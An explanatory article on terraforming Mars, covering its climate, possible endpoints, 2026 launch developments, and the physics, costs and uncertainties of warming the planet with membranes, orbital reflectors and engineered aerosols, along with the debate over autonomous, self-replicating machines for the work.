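# Terraforming Mars: what it would require, and the case for and against leaving the work to autonomous machines

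## Mars today, and what terraforming it would mean

Terraforming means deliberately changing a planet's environment so that life from Earth can survive there. Mars is the usual candidate because it has a solid surface, a day about 40 minutes longer than Earth's, large stores of water ice, and dry channels where rivers once ran. Nobody has started the work, and Kite, Essunfeld and colleagues (2026) concede in *A research roadmap for assessing the feasibility of warming Mars* that no warming method yet meets their criteria for cost, safety and sustainable use of resources. Even the quickest schemes would take decades in a place with few people or none, so most proposals rely on machines for much of the labour, though they differ on how much independence those machines should have.

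### Conditions on the surface

The annual average temperature on Mars is about 210 K, or −63 °C. *The case for Mars terraforming research* (DeBenedictis, Kite and colleagues) puts it nearer −70 °C, though some places climb above 20 °C at their warmest. Mars absorbs only about 125 watts of sunlight per square metre, and its natural greenhouse effect adds only about 5 K of warming, compared with 35 K on Earth. Because Mars has no ocean and little air to store heat, its temperature adjusts to a change in energy supply in less than a year. A working heating scheme would therefore show results quickly, but Mars would cool again just as quickly if the heating stopped.

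The air pressure on Mars is about 6 millibars, compared with roughly 1,013 at sea level on Earth, and the air is almost all carbon dioxide. Stork and DeBenedictis (2025) point out in *How might humans terraform Mars?* that water boils at body temperature when the pressure is below 62 millibars. A person outdoors on Mars therefore needs a pressure suit as well as an oxygen supply. The thin, cold air also keeps pure liquid water from lasting on most of the surface. Ice tends to turn straight into vapour, which carries away so much heat that the remaining ice is hard to melt.

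Kite and colleagues count about 5 million cubic kilometres of water on Mars, far less than Earth has but enough for lakes and small seas. Most of the known ice, however, is in the colder parts of the planet, which DeBenedictis and colleagues estimate would have to warm by at least 30 °C before the ice began to melt. In the warmer regions, the only confirmed water is bound up in minerals and makes up around 2 per cent of the soil by weight.

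Martian soil contains nitrate and other nutrients that plants and microbes need. It also contains perchlorates, salts of chlorine and oxygen that are toxic to people, although some microbes can feed on them. The most damaging ultraviolet light, which ozone blocks on Earth, reaches the ground at about 3 watts per square metre. Mars also has no global magnetic field, and its thin air stops little of the ionizing radiation from the Sun and deep space. DeBenedictis and colleagues regard the radiation as a problem for humans but a minor one for microbes, since a thin screen can block the ultraviolet and still let through enough light for photosynthesis. Low pressure and a lack of oxygen are also less of an obstacle for microbes, since some bacteria grow at 7 millibars without oxygen. Making Mars habitable for hardy microbes would therefore take far less work than making it habitable for people.

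### Four endpoints

People use the word "terraforming" for projects that differ enormously in size. Four endpoints are worth keeping apart.

The smallest form of terraforming is a set of heated patches near a base. A transparent, insulating cover lets sunlight in and holds the heat, so ice melts underneath and crops or microbes can grow there, while the rest of Mars stays as it is. Kite and colleagues think local heating would be enough for about 5,000 people, a population comparable to Antarctica's. They plan the first tests in space five to ten years after the research begins. DeBenedictis and colleagues calculate that plants or electrolysis could produce enough oxygen to make the air in a dome 100 metres tall breathable in one or two years.

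The next step is to warm a region. Builders might roof over large tracts with structures made from Martian materials, an approach some writers call paraterraforming, or warm a whole lowland such as Hellas, a giant impact basin in the southern hemisphere. Stork and DeBenedictis expect that just producing the building materials locally would take decades. The rest of the planet would remain cold and dry.

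The third endpoint is a warmed planet, with surface temperatures raised by 30 to 35 K so that the ground thaws for a season over wide areas and microbes, and later plants, can live in the open. This would take extra heat equal to about four-fifths of the sunlight Mars now absorbs. Stork and DeBenedictis suggest that 30 years might be enough. Kite and colleagues say only that global warming of Mars is at least decades away. People would still need pressure suits, because even if released carbon dioxide doubled the pressure, it would be only about 12 millibars.

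Air that people can breathe without a mask comes last. It would require about 100 to 150 millibars of oxygen around the entire planet. No known technology could produce that quickly, and DeBenedictis and colleagues say that photosynthesis alone would need millennia. Stork and DeBenedictis give "many centuries" in one passage and 10,000 years in another, which suggests how uncertain the figure is.

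These endpoints form a rough sequence, but nobody has to complete it. A person can support heating patches of Mars but oppose warming the whole planet, and Kite and colleagues want every stage of testing to be reversible so that people can stop if the results are bad or the cost is too high. The choice of endpoint also affects the argument about machines. A crew could plausibly tend a few greenhouses by hand, but a 10,000-year project has to continue after every crew, and probably every institution, that started it is gone.

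### A short history

Scientific discussion of terraforming Mars goes back to 1973, when the astronomer Carl Sagan proposed darkening the planet's surface so that it would absorb more sunlight. That alone could warm Mars by about 10 K, and Sagan relied on the climate to amplify the change. Kite and colleagues doubt that it would, because Mars has too little easily accessible carbon dioxide and a tipping point that earlier researchers had hoped for does not sustain warmth. NASA published the first research roadmap in 1976, and a broad review in 1991 urged that future missions find out whether terraforming was feasible. Dozens of spacecraft have gone to Mars since, but few scientists took up the question. Reaching space was so expensive, and scientists knew so little about Martian resources, that detailed study seemed pointless. In Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Is terraforming Mars possible?*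 (2025), the planetary scientist Nina Lanza said that "no one has really addressed" feasibility since 1991. That is slightly too strong, since the European Space Agency ran a three-dimensional climate model of an engineered Mars nearly 15 years ago.

The revival began in April 2024, when the Astera Institute, a research funder in California, and Pioneer Labs, which works on microbes for Mars, held a two-day workshop in Pasadena. According to the *2024 Mars Terraforming Workshop Proceedings* (2024), participants generally agreed that people could warm Mars and give it a photosynthetic biosphere, perhaps in less than a century. A paper in *Nature Astronomy* and a second workshop followed in 2025, and Kite and colleagues published the roadmap in April 2026. The roadmap is more guarded than the proceedings. It takes no position on whether warming Mars is desirable, and it treats a finding that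 Mars cannot be warmed as a useful result.

Nine of the twelve researchers who signed the *Nature Astronomy* paper also signed the roadmap, and the same few organizations hosted the first workshop and support much of the work. This overlap does not make their physics wrong, but the optimistic time estimates come largely from a small group of people who already wanted to study the subject, and outside checks are rare.

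### Mars plans in late 2026

Every version of the project starts with lifting heavy cargo cheaply, and 2026 brought progress on that. SpaceX's Starship is a two-stage rocket that the company intends to reuse in full. It reached orbit for the first time on 28 September, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026). On 14 November, the launch tower's arms caught the returning upper stage for the first time, after a flight of about 22 and a half hours. SpaceX lost the booster on the same flight after it veered offshore and its self-destruct system went off, according to The Vanguard USA's *SpaceX Catches Starship Upper Stage From Orbit on Flight 15* (2026).

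Reaching Mars with Starship requires transferring propellant from one ship to another in orbit, which SpaceX has not yet demonstrated. Starship burns most of its fuel on the way up and has to refill before it can go further. Thomas reports in *Elon Musk Says Starship Needs Just 6–8 Refueling Launches to Reach Moon* that SpaceX hopes to try this in early 2027. The number of refuelling flights needed for each trip is disputed. For the Moon, a NASA safety adviser cited an estimate of about 22, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, answered with six to eight. Kite and colleagues assume ten for each ship to Mars.

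Nearly every cost estimate for terraforming depends on that assumption. Advertised prices today are about $1,000 per kilogram to Earth orbit and $100,000 per kilogram to the Martian surface. The roadmap's calculations use $100 and $2,000. Those lower prices may prove right if propellant transfer and rapid reuse both work, but no company now sells delivery to Mars for anything close to $2,000 per kilogram.

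Plans to send people are much vaguer than plans to send cargo. In July, Musk said he wanted the first supplies on their way to the Moon and Mars by the end of 2026, and people on Mars within five years, according to *马斯克绘太空蓝图*, a Chinese news brief from TMTPost. The cargo date looks unrealistic for a loaded Starship bound for Mars, because the first refuelling attempt is set for 2027. News.at's *NASA hält an Mond-Plänen fest* (2026) reports that NASA has put the Moon first, with plans for a crewed landing in 2028 and a base that people can occupy permanently from the early 2030s. In August, the White House told NASA to look into commercial ways of sending people to Mars, according to *Trump Sets Sights on Mars as the Next Major U.S. Space Goal* (Vargas, 2026).

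NASA's next Mars mission with a projected date will carry only machines. SR-1 Freedom, a spacecraft with a nuclear reactor, is due to launch in late 2028 at the earliest and deliver three helicopters about a year later, according to Marfa Public Radio's *NASA wants to send a nuclear-powered spacecraft to Mars and beyond* (2026). NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, called it a first step toward a ship that could take astronauts to Mars and back, according to *NASA опередило собственный график на 3 года* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT. Even for the Moon, three days away, he promised almost monthly robotic flights from early 2027, so that rovers and equipment would be waiting when the astronauts arrived.

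Money for terraforming research is scarce. The Astera Institute's *Mars terraforming research internships* describes two teams that the institute funds. One, in Emeryville, California, works on basic science and mission design, and the other, near Chicago, makes and tests small batches of particles. Kite leads the research. Kite and colleagues say the whole field makes up a tiny fraction of the world's space research. The next steps they list range from studies that cost less than $300,000 to a pilot factory on Mars that would cost about $3 billion.

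### Few hands, a long way off

The case for machines starts with how much material it would take to warm Mars. One proposal is to fill the air with a haze of tiny manufactured particles that trap heat, called an engineered aerosol. Kite and colleagues calculate that this would take at least 3 million tonnes of particles in the air at once. They also calculate that $35 billion a year would ship less than 18,000 tonnes a year to Mars at their hoped-for price of $2,000 per kilogram. At that rate, the first full load would take more than 160 years to arrive. The particles would therefore have to be made on Mars from local air, ice and rock, which engineers call in situ resource utilization. A base of a few thousand people, busy with staying alive, could not staff an industry of that size. Kite and colleagues want factories on Mars to run robotically with minimal human intervention, though they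 doubt that early systems could meet that demand along with all their others.

"Robotically" covers a wide range of methods. In teleoperation, a person controls a machine directly from a distance, as a drone pilot does. Radio signals take minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so this suits an operator in a Martian base or in orbit around Mars much better than one on Earth. An autonomous machine chooses its own actions toward a goal that people have set. For example, an operator orders a digger to fill a hopper with ice, and the digger picks the route and deals with the boulders. A self-replicating system builds working copies of itself from local materials. People would ship one unit, called a seed factory, and it and its copies would build the rest. If the number of factories doubled every year, one would become about a thousand in ten years and about a million in twenty, which would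 largely remove the shipping problem.

No one has built a machine that can do this from raw rock. Living things do it, but only in conditions that the Martian surface lacks, so some researchers would rely on biology for the growth and use robots for the rest of the work.

The last of these three arrangements adds self-replication, which is distinct from autonomy. A fully autonomous rover decides what to do next but doesn't make more rovers, while a self-copying factory could in principle wait for human approval before each copy. Critics worry about the combination, because a fault in a factory that copies itself unsupervised can pass to every factory descended from it.

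The argument has three main positions. The most ambitious is to send a seed factory and let self-replicating machines multiply until there are enough to work on a planetary scale. A more moderate position is to have people supervise ordinary robots that build and repair, while only the microbes and plants multiply. The third is to wait, at least until a thorough search for Martian life is complete, or to leave Mars as it is for good.

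## What it would take to warm Mars

A planet settles at the temperature where the heat it radiates to space equals the sunlight it absorbs. Warm surfaces radiate far more than cold ones. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, each square metre gives off σT⁴ watts, where T is the temperature in kelvins and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Mars now averages 210 K. Holding it 35 K warmer, at 245 K, would take an extra

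σ × (245⁴ − 210⁴) ≈ 94 watts per square metre.

The planet's area is about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so the total is roughly 1.3 × 10¹⁶ watts. Kite and colleagues treat this as the minimum for a warm season, which they define as about 70 Martian days when temperatures over large areas average above freezing. A yearly average of 245 K is still −28 °C, but Martian summers are so much warmer than the winters that they could average above freezing. The minimum is only a rough guide to what life needs, since some organisms grow in brine below 0 °C.

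That much heat is roughly 650 times all the power people now use on Earth, more than any set of power stations could supply. Sunlight is the only source big enough, so the serious proposals either send more of it to the ground or stop more of the resulting heat from escaping.

The warming also has to be continuous. Kite and colleagues estimate that if the surface warmed by 20 K overnight, Mars would lose the added heat in about five days, even if it radiated only 10 per cent more than it absorbed.

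### Why the older schemes fail

Mars has too little carbon dioxide for one long-standing warming proposal to work. The idea was that frozen carbon dioxide would turn to gas, thicken the air and trap heat, and the heat would release more gas. *The climate and potential habitability of a warm and oxygenated Mars* (Braude, Kite and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 inventory by Jakosky and Edwards, which found that all the known carbon dioxide in buried ice and clinging to soil grains would supply only about 20 millibars. The present pressure is 6 millibars. Kite and colleagues calculate that doubling it would warm the surface by about 5 K, a seventh of what a warm season needs.

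Mars may have more carbon dioxide than the 2018 inventory counted. Kite and colleagues say the pressure could eventually rise more than tenfold, depending on how much the soil holds, but that the release could take a thousand years. None of the methods they recommend depends on that release. Koeppel, Roelofs and colleagues, who argue against terraforming in *What We Could Lose Trying to Make Mars Habitable* (2026), regard the carbon dioxide scheme as debunked but treat the newer proposal to use particles as a different case.

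Artificial greenhouse gases could warm Mars in principle. Fluorocarbons, a family of gases once common in refrigerators, absorb infrared at wavelengths that carbon dioxide lets through. But warming the planet would take more than 100 billion tonnes of them, and nobody has found a source on Mars with enough fluorine to make that much. Ansari, Kite and colleagues (2024), in *Feasibility of keeping Mars warm with nanoparticles*, note that rovers seldom detect fluorine and that most Martian meteorites contain only 15 to 90 parts per million. Even at the top of that range, miners would have to process more than a million billion tonnes of rock. Mars does have chlorine, but gases based on it are toxic to people at small concentrations.

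Importing gas from further out in the solar system would take too much power. Even adding 10 per cent to the mass of the Martian atmosphere over 35 years would require moving 2.5 × 10¹⁶ kilograms of rock and ice out of the Trojan swarm, a group of asteroids that shares Jupiter's orbit, and sending it on a slingshot past Jupiter. That figure optimistically assumes that a tenth of each asteroid is useful gas. Kite and colleagues calculate that the work would need 10¹³ watts, about half of the world's present power consumption, continuously for the whole 35 years. They don't count the ammonia that sunlight would destroy after it arrived.

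### How the 2026 roadmap compares the rest

Kite and 24 colleagues set gases and asteroids aside and compare greenhouse membranes, orbiting reflectors and engineered aerosols. Their roadmap is mostly calculations, with a few early laboratory results. For each method, they estimate the cost at the launch prices they hope for, then list tests with a pass mark, where failing would end that line of work. They think reaching the first decisions, on particles, sail design and small test payloads for Mars, would take three years and about $5 million.

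Several of the authors are judging their own ideas. Wordsworth and Cockell proposed the aerogel covers in 2019, Handmer published a scheme for warming Mars with solar sails in 2024, and Ansari, Mohseni, Ramirez and Kite proposed the metal particles the same year. So the pass marks are probably more useful to an outsider than the cost estimates. Another laboratory can check whether a particle clumps, but it can't check the price of a factory until someone has designed it.

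### Greenhouse membranes

A greenhouse membrane is a transparent cover that would warm an area near a base. It traps heat because it conducts heat poorly and blocks infrared. Silica aerogel, a very light solid made mostly of empty pores, has both properties, and a layer about 3 centimetres thick gives more than 60 K of warming. Engineers already use it to insulate Mars rovers.

Of the three methods, this one has the least uncertain physics, but weight is the obstacle. A 3-centimetre layer weighs 3 kilograms per square metre, so covering one square kilometre takes 3,000 tonnes. Kite and colleagues estimate that shipping alone would cost about $6 billion at the $2,000 per kilogram they hope for. At the $100,000 per kilogram that companies advertise today, it would cost $300 billion.

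Making aerogel on Mars would avoid most of that cost. Production would take an estimated 30 megajoules per kilogram, so a plant with one megawatt of solar power could make enough to cover about 0.3 square kilometres a year. But aerogel starts out as a wet gel, and nobody has worked out how to dry it under Martian conditions. Kite and colleagues are also interested in bioplastic membranes, because microbes could supply the raw material and each habitat could help grow the material for the next. Researchers have demonstrated parts of that cycle in the laboratory, but not the full cycle.

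The membrane also has to keep the water in. Ice that warms up on Mars turns to vapour, drifts away and freezes somewhere colder, so the site loses it permanently. One of the roadmap's tests puts a membrane over ice and imitation Martian soil in a vacuum chamber. To pass, the membrane must lose less than 10 per cent of the ice to vapour and leave more than 90 per cent of the meltwater where people can collect it. A replacement for aerogel has to weigh less than 1 kilogram per square metre. Local warming will stay small unless a factory on Mars, within five years of starting production, makes more membrane than the ships could have carried in its place.

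Tests in space would come next, possibly on the Moon, where the membrane would have to warm the soil by more than 35 K. Kite and colleagues guess that a comparable experiment on Mars would cost $30 million, give or take a factor of two. The membrane could be useful early on, because they calculate that half a hectare of it could draw enough water out of icy soil to make the fuel for one Starship.

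### Orbiting reflectors

In 1993, the Russian engineer Vladimir Syromyatnikov and his colleagues used a mirror in space to light the ground. They unfurled the mirror, which measured more than 300 square metres, from a cargo spacecraft, and it swept a beam 4 kilometres wide and brighter than the full Moon across Europe. A reflector at Mars would light a chosen spot for longer.

Doubling the sunlight on a circle 1 kilometre in radius at a Martian base would take about 750 square kilometres of mirrors orbiting about 750 kilometres up. That is close to the land area of New York City, although only about 20 square kilometres would need to be in view of the base at any one time. Each mirror could reflect light to the base for only part of its orbit, and the beam would spread on the way down because the Sun is a disc. Averaged over a Martian year, one square kilometre of mirror would therefore deliver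 only about 0.6 megawatts to the circle.

Kite and colleagues estimate that this would cost $3.5 billion if the whole spacecraft, including its steering and radio, weighs 20 grams per square metre, and $2 billion if it weighs 10. The best sailcraft built so far is about three times heavier than the 20-gram limit. Both estimates are based on a launch cost of $100 per kilogram to Earth orbit. At today's $1,000 or so, the 20-gram fleet would cost around $17 billion. Shipping prices still affect the cost of the reflectors much less than that of the membranes, because sunlight pushes on a thin mirror hard enough that the reflectors could sail from Earth orbit to Mars by themselves, and they would never have to land.

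In April it was still unclear whether they could do so. Mars has an elongated orbit, so the push from sunlight changes through the year and might disturb a mirror flying close to the planet. In September, *Doubling Sunlight for a Human Mars Base With Orbiting Solar Reflectors* (Essunfeld, Takubo and colleagues, 2026) found that a reflector delivered to an 800-kilometre Earth orbit could sail from there to low Mars orbit. The result is encouraging, but it is a calculation, the paper shares some authors with the roadmap, and no sail has yet made the trip.

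Ground tests are also of limited use, because a thin sheet that unfolds in orbit behaves differently under its own weight. The drop tower in Bremen provides nine seconds of near-weightlessness for objects less than 0.8 metres wide. The roadmap therefore calls for a flight test near Earth in which sunlight alone changes a sail's speed by 1 kilometre per second, more than for any sail so far. A 20-gram sailcraft would need over a month to reach that change. If no design with a mass of 20 grams per square metre or less can reach Mars, Kite and colleagues say that reflectors are unlikely to be affordable for warming.

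Reflectors suit a base or a small region, but the cost rises steeply for larger areas. About 600,000 square kilometres of mirror could vaporise the carbon dioxide ice at the south pole over 35 years, which would double the air pressure. Warming half the planet directly would take 17 million square kilometres of mirror and about $14 trillion, which Kite and colleagues call unaffordable in practice. They mention building the reflectors on one of Mars' small moons instead, but call manufacturing in such weak gravity unproven.

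### Engineered aerosols

Of the three, only aerosols seem to have a chance of warming the whole planet at a price governments might consider. The Martian ground loses heat as infrared light, mostly at wavelengths between 5 and 50 micrometres. Carbon dioxide blocks a band around 15 micrometres, but heat escapes almost freely on either side, near 10 and 22 micrometres. The aerosol particles are meant to block the infrared light at those wavelengths.

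Ansari and colleagues proposed the idea in its current form in 2024. They considered rods of aluminium or iron about 9 micrometres long and sixty times as long as they are wide. A metal rod about half as long as a wave of infrared acts as an antenna. Electrons surge back and forth along the rod, which absorbs and scatters far more infrared than its small size would suggest. Visible light has much shorter waves, and the rods scatter most of it onward to the ground. The rods form a haze high up, where the air is cold, and this haze radiates to space in place of the warmer surface below. Because cold material radiates less, Mars loses less heat than it takes in, and the surface warms until the two match again. Natural Martian dust has the wrong shape and composition for this, and it cools the surface by day.

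In climate models run by Ansari and colleagues, 160 milligrams of rods above each square metre warmed Mars by 30 K or more. The rods were over 5,000 times more effective, by weight, than the best greenhouse gases. However, the models treated the haze as a fixed layer and did not calculate how wind would carry it there. Richardson and colleagues have since simulated the release of particles from the Martian surface, and Kite and colleagues take those results to mean that the interplay between heating and winds is manageable.

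#### How much haze

A short calculation gives the least that could work. The share of infrared that gets straight through a haze is e^−τ, where τ is the optical depth, a measure of how opaque the haze is. At τ = 1, only 37 per cent gets through, and the surface warms by tens of degrees. For round particles,

τ = 3Qm / (4rρ),

where m is the mass of haze above each square metre, r is the particle radius, ρ is the density of the material, and Q is how much infrared a particle intercepts compared with what its own cross-section would block. A good resonant particle can have a Q above 10. Kite and colleagues take Q = 10, a radius of 50 nanometres and a density of 2,000 kilograms per cubic metre, and arrive at about 3 million tonnes for the whole planet. They round the formula up a little; solved exactly, it gives nearer 2 million. The difference hardly matters, because real particles vary by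 more than that. Ansari and colleagues' own minimum for aluminium rods, 20 milligrams per square metre, also comes to about 3 million tonnes.

#### Air or rock as the raw material

Factories could make the particles from Martian air, which is available everywhere on the planet and needs no mining. Electrolysis splits carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide and oxygen, as an experiment called MOXIE has done on Mars. A second reaction turns the carbon monoxide into solid carbon, which the factory shapes into tiny disks of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Some nitrogen is added so that the disks respond to the right wavelengths. Kite and colleagues estimate that about 500 megawatts of power would be enough to warm Mars by 4 K, and about 5 gigawatts would be enough for 35 K. The equipment on the Martian surface today produces less than 1 kilowatt in total.

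The alternative is to extract metal from soil and rock, where aluminium, iron and magnesium are all abundant. To make magnesium, the factory would wash magnesium sulphate out of salty rock with water and heat it until only the oxide remained. It would then remove the oxygen with hot carbon and chill the metal vapour fast enough to stop it from recombining. The process has many steps, and any of them could break down on Mars.

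The evidence is stronger for metal particles than for carbon ones. Mohseni and Bamba, at Northwestern University, made small batches of metal ribbons 8 micrometres long and 2 wide and measured which infrared wavelengths they block. The results matched the simulations. Graphene pieces have also shown strong infrared resonances in experiments, but no laboratory experiment has shown that carbon particles would produce net warming on Mars after accounting for the sunlight they absorb. Soot, for example, would be useless for supporting life because it absorbs light that plants need.

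The ribbon measurements support the claim that metal particles interact with Martian heat in the way warming the planet would require. They do not show how the particles would behave in the air, which is the most uncertain part.

### The yearly upkeep

Particles fall out of the air, so a factory has to keep replacing them. The mass aloft equals the release rate multiplied by the effective particle lifetime, which is how long a particle warms the planet before it clumps, settles for good or breaks down. Turyshev's *Terraforming Mars* (2026), a study from outside the roadmap group, therefore treats particle warming as a maintenance job. The industrial demands depend mainly on how much haze Mars needs and how long each particle lasts.

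Kite and colleagues estimate that warming Mars by 35 K would take 60 litres of solid aluminium a second if the particles last one year. At 2.7 kilograms a litre, that is 162 kilograms a second, or about 5 million tonnes a year. With a lifetime of one year, the air would also hold about 5 million tonnes at any moment. If the haze has to stay that thick, the amount of aluminium needed each year to maintain it changes with the particles' lifetime as follows.

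| Effective particle lifetime | Release rate (litres per second) | Aluminium per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 years | 600 | 51 million tonnes |
| 0.5 years | 120 | 10 million tonnes |
| 1 year | 60 | 5 million tonnes |
| 5 years | 12 | 1 million tonnes |
| 10 years | 6 | 0.5 million tonnes |

Ships from Earth could not deliver particles as fast as they fall out of the air, so the particles have to be made from Martian material. The roadmap's shipping budget is $35 billion a year, based on a benchmark of $1 billion for each degree of warming. That is around a quarter of what all governments now spend on space. If particles stay in the air for a year, it would deliver about one tonne for every 280 needed to replace those that fall. Shipping for longer would not help, because the shipped particles would fall as fast as new ones arrived. The haze would never grow beyond 18,000 tonnes, a fraction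 of one per cent of the amount needed to warm Mars.

Ansari and colleagues' figure of 30 litres a second is half the roadmap's only because they assumed that each particle would last ten years. Their haze contains about 23 million tonnes of metal, and maintaining it would take close to 300 litres a second if particles lasted one year. The roadmap's estimate, which draws on later modelling, is therefore based on much less metal in the air. Even with the ten-year lifetime, Ansari and colleagues expected that this would mean digging up about 20 million cubic metres of surface material a year. They pictured a mine 700 metres across that grows 250 metres longer every year.

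The roadmap estimates that 35 K of warming would cost $14 billion to $45 billion a year, or $0.4 billion to $1.3 billion per degree. For carbon particles, the central estimate is about $19 billion a year. That annual cost would rise to about $190 billion if the particles' lifetime were 0.1 years, or to over $650 billion if shipping stayed at $100,000 per kilogram. These estimates assume that clumping does not shorten the particles' lifetime, but it may well do so.

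### How long a particle lasts

Kite and colleagues call particle lifetime the biggest uncertainty in the aerosol method and say that nobody has measured it under conditions relevant to Mars. They would consider the method unworkable at global scale if models based on tests in Mars-like chambers gave a lifetime of less than half a year, though in one passage they set the requirement at four months.

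Natural particles are only a rough guide to how long engineered ones would stay aloft. They last about a week in Earth's lower atmosphere and about a year in the stratosphere. Dust from a global storm on Mars clears in about three months, which would be too fast for particles meant to warm the planet. The engineered rods should settle more than ten times as slowly as Martian dust, according to Ansari and colleagues, but only while they don't clump together.

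The main worry is clumping, which happens when particles collide and stick. Their number halves in a time of 2/(KN), where N is the number of particles per cubic metre and K measures how readily they collide. Ansari and colleagues assumed 10 rods per cubic centimetre and used the collision rate for small spheres, which gives about six years, though they warned that this was very uncertain. The roadmap gives a rate twenty times higher for long, thin particles. With that rate, the formula gives about four months.

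Natural dust makes clumping worse, because the particles also stick to it. Allowing for dust, Kite and colleagues estimate that metal particles would clump within weeks, and graphene disks within hours or days because an equally effective haze needs many more of them. Electric charge could slow the clumping, because particles with the same charge repel each other. If each dust grain carries more than 30 units of charge, as the most detailed current model predicts, metal particles could stay apart for months or years. Nobody has checked that prediction on Mars. MicroARES, an instrument built to measure the electric field there, was aboard the Schiaparelli lander when it crashed.

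In simulations, rods that clump into bundles of about ten still warm the planet well. Anti-stick coatings might slow the clumping, and wind might lift fallen particles back into the air, as it does with dust. Some researchers hope to design particles that rise when sunlight heats them. These ideas are reasonable to test, but the one-year lifetime assumed in the roadmap's main cost estimates is so far based on calculation.

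In a study released since April, *3D Global Climate Simulations of Synthetic Mars Warming*, Landefeld and Lesch (2026) replaced all the natural dust in a model of Mars with a single dose of aluminium nanoparticles and ran the model for a Martian year without adding more. They also placed a large, bright ice sheet in the Hellas basin to see whether the particles could overcome the cooling caused by the sunlight it reflected. The planet ended up about 3 K colder, on average, than in a comparison run with the same ice sheet and ordinary dust. Some of the carbon dioxide froze, and the air pressure fell by 12 per cent.

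The experiment doesn't test what Ansari and Kite propose. The particles settled out and nothing replaced them, so the haze was thinner on average than the dust in the comparison run, with an optical depth of 0.11 against 0.16. The settling calculation also implies particles around 10 nanometres in radius, whereas the 2024 rods have an effective radius of 380 nanometres. Landefeld and Lesch say that their work proves neither that the method works nor that it fails. It does count against the idea that one big release could start self-sustaining warming.

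### Dust and health

Heating Mars might stir up more natural dust, which blocks sunlight and cools the surface by day. The dust would also collect the engineered particles. Kite and colleagues raise a worse possibility, that clumped particles could cool the planet instead of warming it and the wind could keep putting them back in the air. Researchers can't yet use climate models to estimate how likely any of this is. In November, Braude and colleagues got about 30 K of warming in a global model, but they used an idealised heat-trapping gas in place of the particles and left dust out, because scientists don't understand the Martian dust cycle well enough to predict how it would change.

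*Modelling the long-term impacts of artificial warming on the Martian water cycle* (2026) estimates that about 25 million tonnes of aluminium particles would settle almost evenly over the planet in five Martian years (a little more than nine Earth years), adding a layer about 13 nanometres thick each Martian year. Only about 2 per cent would land within 500 kilometres of the factory, so a base could not avoid the fallout by being far away. Somewhat more would land at whichever pole was in summer, where the particles could change how much sunlight the ice reflects and how fast it vaporises.

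People would carry the particles indoors on boots and suits, and particles a few micrometres across may be a health hazard. The roadmap requires that they pose no danger to animals or plants and that they break down into harmless substances. But they also have to survive for months or years in the dry Martian air, and fall apart quickly only in a warm, damp habitat. Water-soluble coatings, or metal thin enough to rust away, might meet both needs. Nobody has yet confirmed that the metal particles degrade safely.

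Much of this could be learned cheaply on Earth. Kite and colleagues would spend less than $1 million in the first year on choosing a particle or finding that none is good enough. The chosen design would have to warm a simulated Mars by 35 K and still let through more than 60 watts of sunlight per square metre at 50° south in summer. In simulations based on release tests, more than 80 per cent of the particles would have to travel over a kilometre from the source without sticking together. A design that passed would be tested on Mars about five years in, when a lander would release a little over 100 grams of particles and track the plume to a height of more than 100 metres. The test would fail if 20 per cent or more of the particles clumped on the way.

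## From a warmer planet to breathable air

Raising the temperature of Mars by 35 K would melt ice for part of the year, but most other obstacles to life would remain. The air would still be thin carbon dioxide, with almost no oxygen and too little nitrogen to suppress fires or feed plants. Perchlorates would still contaminate the soil, and ultraviolet light would still kill exposed microbes. Thicker air would ease several of these problems.

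### Pressure from frozen carbon dioxide

Each extra millibar of pressure on Mars takes about 3.9 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of gas, or nearly 4 trillion tonnes. The best-mapped supply is the carbon dioxide ice buried at the south pole. Kite and colleagues estimate its mass at 2.8 × 10¹⁶ kilograms, enough to roughly double the present pressure of 6 millibars.

Warming the planet would turn this ice to gas, but engineered aerosols warm the poles poorly, so the release could take about 1,000 years. Orbiting reflectors could vaporize it in 35 years if the ice absorbed an extra 4 × 10¹³ watts throughout that time, about twice humanity's present power use. A thin layer of dark sand would make the ice absorb three times as much sunlight and cut the mass of reflectors needed by about two-thirds.

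Estimates of the final pressure differ mainly because nobody knows how much carbon dioxide clings to soil grains beyond the known 20 millibars. DeBenedictis and colleagues allow for up to about 100 millibars from various sources, and Kite and colleagues think the pressure could pass 60 millibars. Older estimates were far higher. In *Technological Requirements for Terraforming Mars*, Zubrin and McKay (1993) wrote that the soil and the south pole might still hold enough for 300 to 600 millibars.

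Gas in the soil would also come out slowly, because heat takes time to travel down. The time to reach a given depth is roughly the depth squared divided by the soil's thermal diffusivity, which the InSight lander's heat probe put at about 4 × 10⁻⁸ square metres per second. Warmth at the surface would therefore take about 80 years to reach 10 metres down and 2,000 years to reach 50.

Even a modest rise in pressure would help. At 6 millibars, water boils below 10 °C, so wet soil can freeze at night and boil in the afternoon. Braude and colleagues calculate that tripling the pressure would raise the boiling point by about 10 K. Temperature and pressure have to rise together, because the team also found that strong greenhouse warming at that pressure would make afternoons too hot and leave less habitable ground than no artificial warming.

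Extra carbon dioxide is poisonous to people. An essay in the space magazine ROOM (2014) puts the most a person can tolerate at about 10 millibars, and Braude and colleagues put it at 3. The air on Mars already contains nearly 6 millibars of carbon dioxide. Something would later have to remove most of whatever gas thickens the air early on.

### The first organisms

Photosynthesis could remove the carbon dioxide and supply oxygen. However, Kite and colleagues say that while microbes from Earth can survive each Martian stress individually, no known organism can grow in open Martian soil under all of them at once. They rank this among the project's most serious risks.

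DeBenedictis and colleagues list five stresses that an organism on Mars would face: low pressure, perchlorates and related salts, cold, radiation, and a shortage of usable water, because salts bind water that cells need. One bacterium grows at 7 millibars, another at −12 °C, and a yeast in a 23 per cent perchlorate solution, but an organism for Mars would need all three abilities. DeBenedictis and colleagues think genetic engineering and selection in Mars-like chambers may produce one. Braude and colleagues agree that engineering is probably necessary, but say nobody knows whether it would be enough.

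Records of the cold that organisms can survive can be a misleading guide to which ones could produce oxygen on Mars, because a dormant organism makes none. The desert moss *Syntrichia caninervis* resumes growing after being kept in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C, but no known single-celled organism grows below −20 °C.

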